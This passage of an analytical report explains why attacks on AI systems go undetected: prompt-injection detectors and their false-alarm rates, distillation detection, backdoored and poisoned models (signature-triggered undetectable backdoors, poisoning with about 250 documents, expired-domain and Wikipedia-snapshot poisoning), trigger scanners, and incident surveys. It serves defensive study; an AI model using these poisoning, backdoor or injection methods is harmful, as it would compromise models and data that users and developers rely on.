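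Four of the twelve defences were filters that screen text for attacks. Automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. The conditions favoured the attackers, who had generous computing power and more feedback from the filters than a real service would normally give. But the human participants, who had less information, also beat every defence they faced. Many of the successful texts looked harmless out of context, and a filter strict enough to flag them would also flag a lot of legitimate text. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. A company that relies on a filter will therefore mostly detect, and be able to report, attacks that took little effort.

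Models have since become better at ignoring injected instructions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8.

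Adaptive attacks remain much stronger than fixed ones. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested injections from live websites on seven AI agents, not including Opus 5. The original injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. When an automated attacker revised each injection in response to the agent's behaviour, with up to 64 attempts per task, the success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five.

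Resisting an attack is also different from detecting it. A model can defeat an attack by ignoring an injected instruction and finishing the user's task, but the company doesn't learn of the attempt unless something flags the text. A model can also follow an injection on a page that it identifies as an attack when asked to classify it. Chen and colleagues had models classify pages and, separately, carry out tasks on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that page as an attack in the classification test.

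### What prompt injection detectors catch in 2026

The best results in *BrowseSafe++* come from a small detector that Chen and colleagues trained to detect injections. Their collection contains 38,675 pairs of web pages, with the pages in each pair differing only in whether they contain an injection. About 32,000 of the injections come from live websites. On pages in HTML, the detector caught about 98% of the attacks and flagged 1.35% of the harmless pages. OpenAI's much larger GPT-6 Astra, which had no special training for the task, caught about 97% of the attacks but flagged 14% of the harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 4% of the harmless pages but caught only about 80% of the attacks.

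The small detector had an advantage because it learned from other pages in the same collection. Its false positive rate also rose to 7.4% when the researchers converted the pages to Markdown, a simpler text format. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested how well such scores carry over from one setting to another by running 15 detectors on text that an AI agent receives from its tools, such as emails, bank records and shop listings. The text came from two simulated environments for agents, AgentDojo and τ-bench, and from BIPIA, an older collection of emails, tables and code. The table shows the share of injections that four of the detectors caught when Liu set their thresholds to flag 1% of harmless texts.

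| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

A buyer who looked only at the last column would choose PIGuard, which misses nearly every attack in AgentDojo. Its developers trained it on complete BIPIA inputs, while Horizon-Labs was trained on texts like those an agent receives. The form of the training data mattered more than whether the data included a particular attack. Liu used fixed attacks, so a determined attacker would lower these figures.

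False alarms varied even more. At their default settings, some detectors flagged no harmless tool outputs and one flagged 93% of those in τ-bench. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to the message "Password updated." It flagged about 30% of the harmless outputs in AgentDojo, which would have interrupted 60% of the tasks, because a task involves several outputs and one false alarm stops it. Even with a false alarm rate of 1%, an agent that reads 50 texts in a task would have a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent.

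Headline scores can hide how poorly a detector separates attacks from harmless text. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), a published classifier from deepset caught every attack and had an overall accuracy of 73%, but it also flagged 332 of the 418 harmless prompts. Flagging every prompt would have been 66% accurate, because two-thirds of the test prompts were attacks. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested nine detectors on long documents. On one task, reviewing scientific papers, three flagged practically every document and two flagged practically none, so those five were no help in telling attacks from harmless text.

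### Ten real alerts among ten thousand

Even a far better detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million queries a day, of which 10 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of malicious queries and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, much lower than most of the rates above. On an average day it produces

10 × 0.99 = 9.9 true alerts, and

9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false alerts.

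Only about one alert in a thousand is real. If an analyst needs five minutes for each, a day's alerts take more than 830 hours to review, which would require about 104 people working eight-hour shifts. The false positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million for half the alerts to be real. The best detector in *BrowseSafe++* has a false positive rate of 1.35%, which would produce 135,000 false alerts a day on the same traffic.

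The general formula is

share of alerts that are real = *p* × *c* / (*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*),

where *p* is the share of inputs that are malicious, *c* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the false positive rate. When *p* is tiny, *f* matters much more than *c*. Raising the catch rate from 99% to 100% in the example adds one true alert every ten days. Halving the false positive rate removes 5,000 false alerts a day.

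Chen and colleagues' collection gives a rough idea of how many suspicious pages contain injections. Between September 2025 and September 2026, a classifier flagged about 603,000 pages that a working browser agent had read. The researchers added a sample of pages that matched simple text patterns and removed duplicates, leaving about 1.09 million candidates. Three large language models then examined each page twice, and the researchers kept pages with at least four of six votes for an injection. Only 58,036 pages, or 5.3%, met that threshold. The text patterns probably brought in many harmless pages, so 5.3% is not the classifier's success rate. But even if every confirmed page came from the classifier, only about one in ten of the pages it flagged were confirmed.

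The usual remedy is to run a second detector on the inputs that the first one flags. If the second detector also had a false positive rate of 0.1% and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, it would reduce the 10,000 false alerts to about 10. In practice the mistakes overlap, because a harmless email about prompt injection looks suspicious to both detectors. The second detector also discards some real attacks that the first one caught.

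A company can avoid the work of investigating flagged requests by letting software block them automatically. This may protect users well enough, even if it also blocks some legitimate requests. But nobody learns which blocked requests were attacks, so the company has no confirmed cases to disclose.

### Extraction spread over many accounts

A single extraction query can look like ordinary use. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Such a prompt becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

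Legitimate customers can produce similar patterns. A retailer that uses a model to sort a million product reviews also sends repetitive prompts on a narrow subject, perhaps through several accounts. The provider usually can't see what a customer does with the answers.

Limits on each account don't help much if the attacker has enough accounts. The 24,000 or so accounts in Anthropic's case averaged roughly 670 queries each, which a busy software developer could send in a few days. Anthropic also found a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the extraction queries with unrelated requests from other customers.

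A detector for extraction therefore has to look at many queries together. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare batches of 1,500 incoming queries with past queries that they assume to be harmless. Software converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that it can calculate how similar any two queries are. The detector then computes

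difference = (average similarity within the new batch) + (average similarity within the old batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the two batches).

The result is close to zero when both batches contain the same mix of queries, and it rises when the new batch contains many queries on an unusual subject. The researchers set the threshold by comparing harmless batches with each other and choosing a value that 95% of the results fall below.

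In tests on 14 combinations of attack and ordinary traffic, the detector flagged 0.3% of harmless batches. It caught every batch in which at least a quarter of the queries came from the attacker, 94% of batches with a 10% share, and 59% with a 5% share. With batches of 100 queries instead of 1,500, it caught only about 5% of those with a 10% attacker share and 1% of those with a 5% share.

Checking queries in batches eases the base-rate problem. Ten million queries a day make about 6,700 batches of 1,500, and a false alert on 0.3% of them gives 20 a day, which a small team could investigate. But an attacker who sends 100,000 queries accounts for only 1% of the traffic, below the lowest share in the tests. Checking each account separately doesn't solve this, because an account with 670 queries never fills a batch. The provider first has to work out which accounts belong together. If it can,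 almost every query in the combined batch comes from the attacker, and detection becomes easy.

The method also depends on clean records of past traffic. When Liu and colleagues put attack queries into 5% of the supposedly harmless reference data, the detector flagged 63% of harmless batches. An attacker who was already active when the provider collected its reference data could therefore make the detector useless. Attackers can also choose queries that look more ordinary. In one test where 5% of queries were attacks, this reduced detection from 84% to 70%, but it also lowered the copied model's accuracy from 76% to 67%.

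Older detectors did worse on text. One designed to catch attacks on image models flagged 52% of ordinary users and 49% of attackers.

Providers have information that this detector doesn't use. Anthropic linked accounts through shared payment methods, coordinated timing, network addresses and other data attached to the requests, and it has built tools to find coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts. It detected one campaign in progress. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the release of Claude Fable 5, prompts to that model also pass through classifiers that flag distillation attempts. Anthropic's description of the campaigns gives no catch rate or false positive rate for its monitoring. The 24,000 accounts are the ones it found, and a campaign whose accounts it never linked would look like thousands of unrelated customers.

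## Why poisoned and backdoored models pass inspection

Ordinary testing misses a backdoor because the model behaves normally on every input that lacks the trigger. The backdoor stays in the model's weights for as long as anyone uses the model, so a buyer has more time to look for it than for a malicious prompt, which is gone in seconds unless someone logs it.

Suppose a company downloads a model that sorts customers' emails into "urgent" and "routine". An attacker has trained it to mark any email containing the words "amber ladder Tuesday" as routine. The company tests the model on 10,000 real emails, none of which contains the phrase, and the model does as well as a clean one. If the company finds no malicious behaviour in these tests, it can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 ordinary emails would trigger any. That conclusion is correct but offers no protection,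 because the attacker will deliberately include the phrase in an email.

Trying every possible trigger isn't practical either. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typical vocabulary has at least 50,000 of them. A vocabulary of 50,000 allows 50,000³, or 125 trillion, three-token sequences. Testing them all at 1,000 a second would take about 4,000 years, and each extra token multiplies that time by 50,000.

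A backdoor's trigger may be something other than a phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier work in which the trigger was a set of short strings scattered through a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) also lists sentence structure and writing style as possible triggers.

### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

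Some backdoors would survive much better tests than these. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) imagines a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested. The company could then sell approvals to applicants.

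In the formal definition, an honest training procedure produces a classifier *h*, while the attacker's procedure produces a different classifier, *h*′, together with a key. Anyone with the key can turn an input *x* into a nearby input *x*′ that *h*′ classifies the opposite way. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell *h*′ from *h* with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. An algorithm is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

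The definition has two versions. One is for an inspector with query access, who sees only inputs and answers. The other is for an inspector with full access, who also has the weights and the training data.

The construction for query access uses a digital signature scheme, the method that software companies use to prove that an update is genuine. The scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce one. The attacker builds the backdoor like this:

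1. Treat every input as a message *m* followed by a block of digits *z* that hardly affects its meaning. In an image, *z* could be the lowest binary digit of a few hundred colour values.
2. Add a routine to the model that uses the public key to check whether *z* is a valid signature of *m*.
3. If it isn't, return the original model's answer. If it is, return the attacker's answer.

To trigger the backdoor, the attacker signs *m* and writes the signature into *z*. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature. If each message has one valid 256-bit signature, the chance is 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or roughly 1 in 10⁷⁷. An inspector who found any input on which the two models differ would have forged a signature, so finding such an input is as hard as breaking the signature scheme.

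Reading the model's code doesn't help an inspector find an input that triggers the backdoor, but it may reveal that the model contains a signature check. This construction therefore hides the backdoor only from inspectors who can query the model but can't read its code. It also benefits the attacker because even someone who has seen many triggered inputs can't make a new one.

The constructions for full access apply to simple networks with a single hidden layer whose weights are random numbers that training never adjusts. The attacker leaves the training program and data unchanged but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. In one of the constructions, adding the secret key to an input reverses the sign of every hidden unit's output, which reverses the model's answer. To detect the backdoor, an inspector would have to distinguish the patterned numbers from truly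 random ones. This backdoor is easier to copy because the attacker adds the same key to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can trigger it at will.

| Inspector's access | Models covered | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | any classifier | some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse (one-way functions) |
| Weights and training data | one hidden layer of random cosine units | certain problems about high-dimensional grids (lattices) are hard |
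| Weights and training data | one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a common and simpler type | it is hard to find a group of fully connected points hidden in a random network (planted clique) |

Goldwasser and colleagues call the full-access results a proof of concept. These results do not cover large language models, whose training adjusts all the layers. The researchers also showed that further training may not remove a backdoor, because an attacker can rebuild any network with one extra layer so that the standard training method leaves it unchanged.

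All three assumptions could be false. A faster algorithm for one of these problems wouldn't be enough to overturn the theorem, which requires only that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. An attacker could respond with a longer key. Planted clique has the smallest margin, since known algorithms already solve it in far less than exponential time. Kaneko's October 2026 paper still treats a close relative of the lattice problem as hard.

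Kaneko's own result limits where the assumptions apply without changing them. An attacker who can only add labelled examples to the training data relies on training to teach the model which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, and the attack fails. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker's and defender's success rose together when the rule was learnable. When the rule was as hard as the lattice problem, both stayed at chance.

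This result does not apply to the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, because the attacker plants them through the random numbers or the code. It is also of limited use for discovering a backdoor, because the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor. Kaneko expects these examples to come from deliberate attack exercises or from the investigation of an incident. The result can therefore help an investigator who already suspects an attack, but not a buyer who has no reason to suspect one.

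### How little poisoned data is enough

Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data. Even 0.1% of a large model's training data is a lot of text, so large models seemed harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

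The researchers trained 72 models in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data and repeated each run three times. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger.

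With 250 documents the attack worked at every size, and with 100 it didn't work. The researchers measured how improbable the model's output became after the trigger, using a standard score called perplexity. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text, and the successful attacks produced rises of more than 200. For the largest model, the poison came to

250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens,

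or 0.00016% of its 260 billion training tokens. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share during fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

Finding so few poisoned documents is a severe version of the problem that detectors face with prompts. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the largest training set has about 260 million documents, and roughly one in a million is poisoned. A filter that wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean documents would flag 260,000 of them. A filter may easily catch random gibberish, but an attacker with a different goal could write fluent text.

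The figure of 250 applies to a simple behaviour in models much smaller than today's largest. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that developers use to make a model helpful and safe before release. In a related experiment, where the trigger made the model switch from English to German, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

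In a later experiment, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) addressed both the simple behaviour and the further training. Zhang trained three models with up to 4 billion weights on poisoned text, then used only clean data to train them as agents that operate a computer. The backdoor survived this second stage. When 0.1% of the original training text was poisoned, the largest model ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time when the trigger was present and behaved normally otherwise. The attack still worked some of the time at 0.0005%. These models are also small, but the success rate increased with size.

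Attackers can also target the later stages of training. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft article from November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

### Getting poison into web-scale datasets

An attacker also needs to get the documents into someone's training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated two ways to do this.

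The first attack exploits datasets that contain captions and web addresses instead of image files, so each user must download the images from the original sites. If a site's owner lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy the name and serve different images from the same addresses. For under $60 a year, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the about 400 million images in LAION-400M. In a simulated attack on that dataset, replacing 1,000 images was enough to make a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

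The other method exploits Wikipedia's snapshots, which many developers use for training. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but Wikipedia copies its articles twice a month in a predictable order. An attacker can edit an article just before it is copied, and the snapshot keeps the edit even after a volunteer removes it from the live page.

Carlini and colleagues bought expired domains that ten datasets linked to and recorded the requests that arrived. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they returned an error message instead.

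They also searched for domains that had changed owner and now served different images, which would suggest that someone had already carried out the domain attack. In CC3M, a dataset of about 3 million images for which they had the originals, they found one such domain, owned by a speculator who was showing advertisements. A stricter comparison found two more, but their owners had only let the registration lapse temporarily and re-encoded the images.

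The researchers also found no evidence of an attack in LAION-400M, but their search there was weaker. They had only numerical summaries of the original images, and about 4 million of the 5.6 million domains hosted at least one changed image. They examined a few thousand of those domains, including the 700 with the most changes. A careful attacker who changed a few images on one obscure site could easily have escaped notice, and the search wasn't designed to find someone who had broken into a site without buying it. The result is good evidence against large, crude attacks on these two datasets before late 2022.

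### What scanners detect

Researchers have tried to find triggers without testing every phrase. For image models, a program can start with a random pattern and adjust it gradually until the model's answer changes. Text doesn't allow such small adjustments, because there is nothing halfway between two words. The attacker's intended output is also unknown, so the program has to search for the trigger and the output together. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that such searches swing back and forth without settling.

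The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes a test on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. The older search methods scored zero on almost every model under a strict standard, which required the model to produce the exact output that the search had predicted. The evaluators therefore had to use a looser measure of similarity to compare the methods.

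BAIT, a newer scanner in the same test, looks for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. Backdoor training also makes a model tend to complete the attacker's intended response without the trigger, if it is given an ordinary prompt and the first token of that response. A scanner can therefore try each token in the vocabulary as the first token, which takes 50,000 attempts per prompt instead of 125 trillion. But this works only if the attacker wants a fixed response.

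Microsoft released a scanner in February 2026 that relies on three other side effects. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them, and they repeat fragments of them when a tester enters the formatting markers that normally open a conversation. A trigger also draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output much less varied. Part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't need to find the exact phrase. It collects memorised text from the model, picks out phrases that recur, scores each by these signs and returns a ranked list of possible triggers.

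*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) poisoned with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In a harder test, where the backdoor made the model write many kinds of insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of the six models.

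Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so a customer who can only access a model through a provider can't use it.

An outside test suggests that backdoored models don't always output the examples they memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about a fictional world such as Harry Potter's. Only one of 512 unprompted outputs had anything to do with the backdoor. The researchers tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner, not the complete program. The scanner also works best on fixed phrases, and their trigger was a manner of speaking, though an attacker could choose that kind of trigger too.

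Other methods have done well under narrow conditions:

- Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger by reading the weights of two types of small model without running them. This worked for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. When the attacker knew about the method and disguised the layers it reads, it worked for 0 of 16. In half of those models the disguise was random noise, and the backdoor still worked every time.
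- *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that identified all three backdoored models in a small trial, but it also marked all five clean models as suspicious.
- Detectors that read a model's internal activity have separated triggered from normal inputs almost perfectly in models that researchers backdoored for the purpose. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) warns that backdoors planted early in training may work through the model's normal machinery, in which case a search for unusual activity would miss them.

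In nearly all of these tests, the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so they knew which models were infected. The results show how well a scanner finds known types of backdoor, but not how many it misses among models that real attackers have altered, because nobody has a confirmed collection of those.

### Checking where the model and data came from

In November 2026, Microsoft researchers presented Lazarus, a technique that plants a backdoor by editing a model's weights directly, without any poisoned data (*Lazare, veni foras*, 2026). It takes over fewer than ten neurons (small units of the network) that are normally almost inactive (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). In one example, a change of date during a routine task made an agent download and run the attacker's program. The attacker needs access to the stored weights,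 for instance through a stolen account. Microsoft has not seen criminals use the technique.

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can spot such edits when asked to examine the weights. But reliable detection requires a copy of the original weights for comparison. The comparison shows whether the changes are spread throughout the model, as in ordinary fine-tuning, or are large and confined to a few places, as with Lazarus.

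Comparing a model file with a trusted original is much easier than searching it for hidden behaviour. The inspector doesn't have to guess the trigger, the attacker's goal or how the behaviour was hidden, because any unexplained difference is a reason to investigate. But if the original was already poisoned, the inspector has to examine the training data.

The same approach works for data. If the people who compile a dataset publish a cryptographic fingerprint of every image, users can discard any image that has changed since, and an attacker gains nothing by buying an expired domain. When Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets, only two small collections of face photographs had cryptographic fingerprints, and nearly all the available download programs ignored them. One large family of datasets had fingerprints for the addresses and captions but not for the images. Six of the ten datasets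 adopted the recommended checks after the researchers contacted the maintainers, but three more large datasets were later released without them.

Strict checks also reject harmless images. Within five months of LAION-400M's release, about 175 million of its images, more than 40% of the total, had changed, mostly for harmless reasons such as resizing. A user who insisted on exact matches would have lost at least that many. Accepting small changes keeps more of the data but gives an attacker some room to alter images.

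Fingerprints don't help against the Wikipedia attack, because the poisoned edit is part of the official snapshot and the snapshot's fingerprint is correct. For this attack, Carlini and colleagues recommend copying articles in a random order, or delaying publication to include moderators' corrections. Even a developer with complete records of the data and the training program could miss the full-access backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, because the attacker changes only the random numbers used in training. A customer would have to supply those numbers, or require proof that the company had generated them honestly.

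## Telling an attack from an ordinary failure

Models make mistakes even when no one is attacking them. A model that is right 99% of the time and handles a million items a day makes 10,000 mistakes a day. Anyone who notices one has good reason to treat it as an ordinary error and just correct it. People can therefore notice, discuss and correct a wrong output caused by an attack without recognising that an attack took place.

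### A fraud model that gets worse

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 fraudulent payments a week and its model catches 90% of them. The weekly figure varies by chance even if nothing changes, because some weeks bring harder cases. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation:

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points.

If the model catches only 87% one week, the figure has fallen by more than three standard errors. Chance alone would produce a figure that low about one week in a thousand, so the bank's engineers should look for a cause.

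Several causes predict the same fall. Customers may have switched to a new payment app, so that their payments no longer resemble the training data. Engineers call this kind of change drift. Alternatively, an attacker may have poisoned the data that the bank used to retrain the model. Suppose the engineers know from experience that drift is 200 times as likely as poisoning. Bayes' rule gives the odds once they have seen the fall:

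new odds = old odds × (chance of this fall under drift / chance of this fall under poisoning).

If drift and poisoning are equally likely to cause a three-point fall, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 200 to 1. The engineers now know something is wrong, but they have no more reason than before to suspect poisoning rather than drift.

They can learn more by running the previous version of the model on this week's payments. If the old version also catches 87%, the payments have changed. If it still catches 90%, the problem is in the new version, which could have been damaged by a coding error, careless labelling or poisoning. An attacker may also be the reason the payments changed. For example, a fraudster who discovers that the model blocks transfers above $5,000 can evade it by splitting a large transfer into small ones. In the bank's weekly figures, this looks like any other drift.

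A backdoor can be much harder to notice. Suppose it lets through five payments a week that the model would otherwise have caught. The catch rate drops from 90% to 89.5%, a fall of about half a standard error, and a clean model does that badly in roughly three weeks out of ten. Averaging over *n* weeks reduces the standard error to 0.95/√*n* points, so after 15 weeks the half-point fall would equal two standard errors. But this assumes that nothing else affects the catch rate, and ordinary drift could easily move it by half a point in that time.

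The fall is even smaller if the five victims don't notice the payments, because a bank often learns of a missed fraud only when a customer reports it. The bank then knows of 995 frauds and has caught 895 of them, or 89.95%.

### Mistakes that look like sabotage

People who label training data make mistakes when they are tired, rushed or given unclear instructions, and an attacker can poison a model with the same kind of wrong labels. One respondent to *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, a 2022 survey of 139 practitioners, said that employees of a partner company had stalled or sabotaged the labelling because they felt threatened by automation. Without a known motive, wrong labels could equally come from sabotage or a badly written manual. Even errors that all favour one product might only mean that everyone misread the same rule.

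Another respondent described the opposite problem, an accident that resembled an attack. One family of malware had become so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than the previous one. The respondent compared this to poisoning but blamed a poorly configured filter. An attacker who deliberately flooded the company with samples might have produced much the same training data.

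AI agents can fail in more ways than a classifier. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an agent may choose the wrong tool, give it the wrong instructions or use several tools in the wrong order, even without a faulty tool or an injected instruction. Some failures arise only when components interact, so engineers who test each part separately find nothing wrong. Logs can add to the confusion if they record where an agent clicked on a web page but not that the button there approved a payment.

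### Incident records with no category for attacks

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, analysed incidents that Microsoft recorded between June 2020 and February 2024. They examined the severe ones in detail and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Share of severe incidents |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as faulty hardware or networks | 27.2% |
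| Configuration | 24.5% |
| Code bugs | 21.5% |
| Incorrect use by customers | 14.1% |
| Mistakes by operators | 12.7% |

The list has no category for attacks, although at least one incident involved a malicious user who had bypassed a limit on the size of requests. Engineers blocked the user and enforced the limit, which the researchers cite as an example of an improvised fix. The user abused the service rather than attacking the model, but the case shows how an incident with a known culprit can be counted simply as a reliability problem.

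An attack and a hardware fault can produce the same symptom. Faulty graphics chips sometimes make a language model write gibberish, and the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in their experiments did the same. An engineer who sees gibberish from a service that runs on thousands of chips will sensibly check the hardware first. If the gibberish doesn't return, the engineer may stop there, but a backdoor also produces no more gibberish until someone uses the trigger again.

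Engineers often have to restore a service before they understand what went wrong. In the study of severe incidents at Microsoft, they resolved 15.2% by returning to an earlier version of the software or its settings, and another 19.7% ended without a repair. Restoring an earlier version of a model could remove a poisoned one before anyone discovers the poisoning, and an attack could seem to end by itself when the attacker stops. The study contains no evidence that either happened at Microsoft, but it was unlikely to capture quiet attacks because it covered severe incidents for which engineers had already documented a cause.

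### What 139 practitioners reported

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* surveyed practitioners on whether they had ever experienced a "circumvention" of their AI-based workflows, products or systems. Of the 139 respondents, 24 (17.3%) said yes. The survey then asked them to describe the most severe case, and most of the answers did not describe an attack on a model.

| What the respondent described | Respondents |
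|---|---|
| An attack on a model | 5 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| Another security problem, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency | 4 |
| Nothing, or something too vague to classify | 9 |

The researchers classified three of the five attacks as evasion and two as poisoning. One evasion case involved job seekers who flooded a system with applications to work out the best strategy. The other two involved image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and both respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. One poisoning case was the sabotaged labelling. In the other, the respondent wrote only that someone had retrained machine learning systems to give false outputs.

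Five respondents out of 139 is 3.6%, or 2.2% without the two doubtful vehicle cases. The share could also be much higher, because some of the nine unclear answers may refer to attacks on models, and the researchers could only assume that the six data breaches did not. If all 15 answers referred to such attacks, the total would be 20 respondents, or 14.4%. Even in a random sample with no unclear answers, a count of five would be compatible with a true share between about 1% and 8%.

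The sample was not random. The researchers began with their own contacts and then messaged members of online communities, including one for a toolkit that tests models against attacks. People interested in attacks were probably more willing to respond, which would raise the figure. Nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined because they lacked knowledge or exposure, or considered the subject irrelevant to their field, which would also raise it. One person declined because of confidentiality, and about 35 respondents were academics with no industry experience, who had little opportunity to see an attack on a company. Both of these would lower the figure. Nobody can tell from the survey which effects were larger.

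The result is also not a rate, because the question had no time limit and two respondents could have worked for the same organisation. Eight people had experienced more than four circumventions each, but the survey asked them to describe only one.

Self-reporting adds its own errors. People can report only the attacks they recognised, so respondents would have answered no if a competitor had copied their model without their knowledge. Some respondents also had trouble distinguishing threats. One described users who tested comments to learn what would trigger a spam filter and then shared the results. This is preparation for evasion, but the respondent gave it as an example of membership inference. Six others considered evasion relevant but did not regard it as a security problem. One of them suggested that it might be overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely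 and handles new ones badly. Someone with that view could see a successful evasion attack and record it as a training problem.

The researchers tested respondents' understanding with an invented threat, in which an attacker alters training data to delete a model that nobody has trained yet. Respondents rated it far less relevant than the real attacks, but some were still highly concerned about it.

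Respondents who said they knew about attacks on models did not report significantly more circumventions than the rest. If ignorance hid many attacks, these respondents should have reported more, so the result counts against that idea. But the comparison covered every kind of circumvention, including cryptocurrency mining, and only 24 people had reported any, so it could have missed a real difference.

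### Newer surveys with higher figures

More recent surveys of companies give much higher figures. The research and advisory company Gartner (2025) surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders between March and May 2025. Of these, 32% said their organisation had experienced an attack on an AI application through its prompt, and 29% reported an attack on the infrastructure of their generative AI applications in the previous 12 months.

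IBM includes similar questions in its annual research on data breaches. Its *13% of organizations reported breaches of AI models or applications* (2025) also found that 8% of organisations did not know whether they had suffered such a breach. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) put the share that reported a breach targeting AI models or applications at more than 20%.

Attacks may well have become more common since 2022, because far more companies now use language models that read text from strangers. But the IBM figures do not measure how common attacks are among companies in general. According to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated*, the 2026 research covered 602 organisations that had all experienced a data breach. Including organisations without a breach would probably lower the percentage.

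The phrase "AI models or applications" also covers a lot of ordinary software. Joos (2026), in *92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*, reports that the breaches rarely started with the model itself. In about one in five affected companies, attackers entered through a compromised programming interface, a connected application or a badly configured cloud service. Security teams already know how to recognise these conventional break-ins.

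Gartner's question about prompts comes closer to attacks on models, but a security leader could answer yes whether a filter had blocked one clumsy attempt or an attacker had stolen customer records. In the 2022 survey, only five of the 24 people who answered yes described an attack on a model. The proportion may differ among Gartner's respondents, but the example shows how much a percentage can change when researchers ask what happened.

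### Engineers watch the model and analysts watch for intruders

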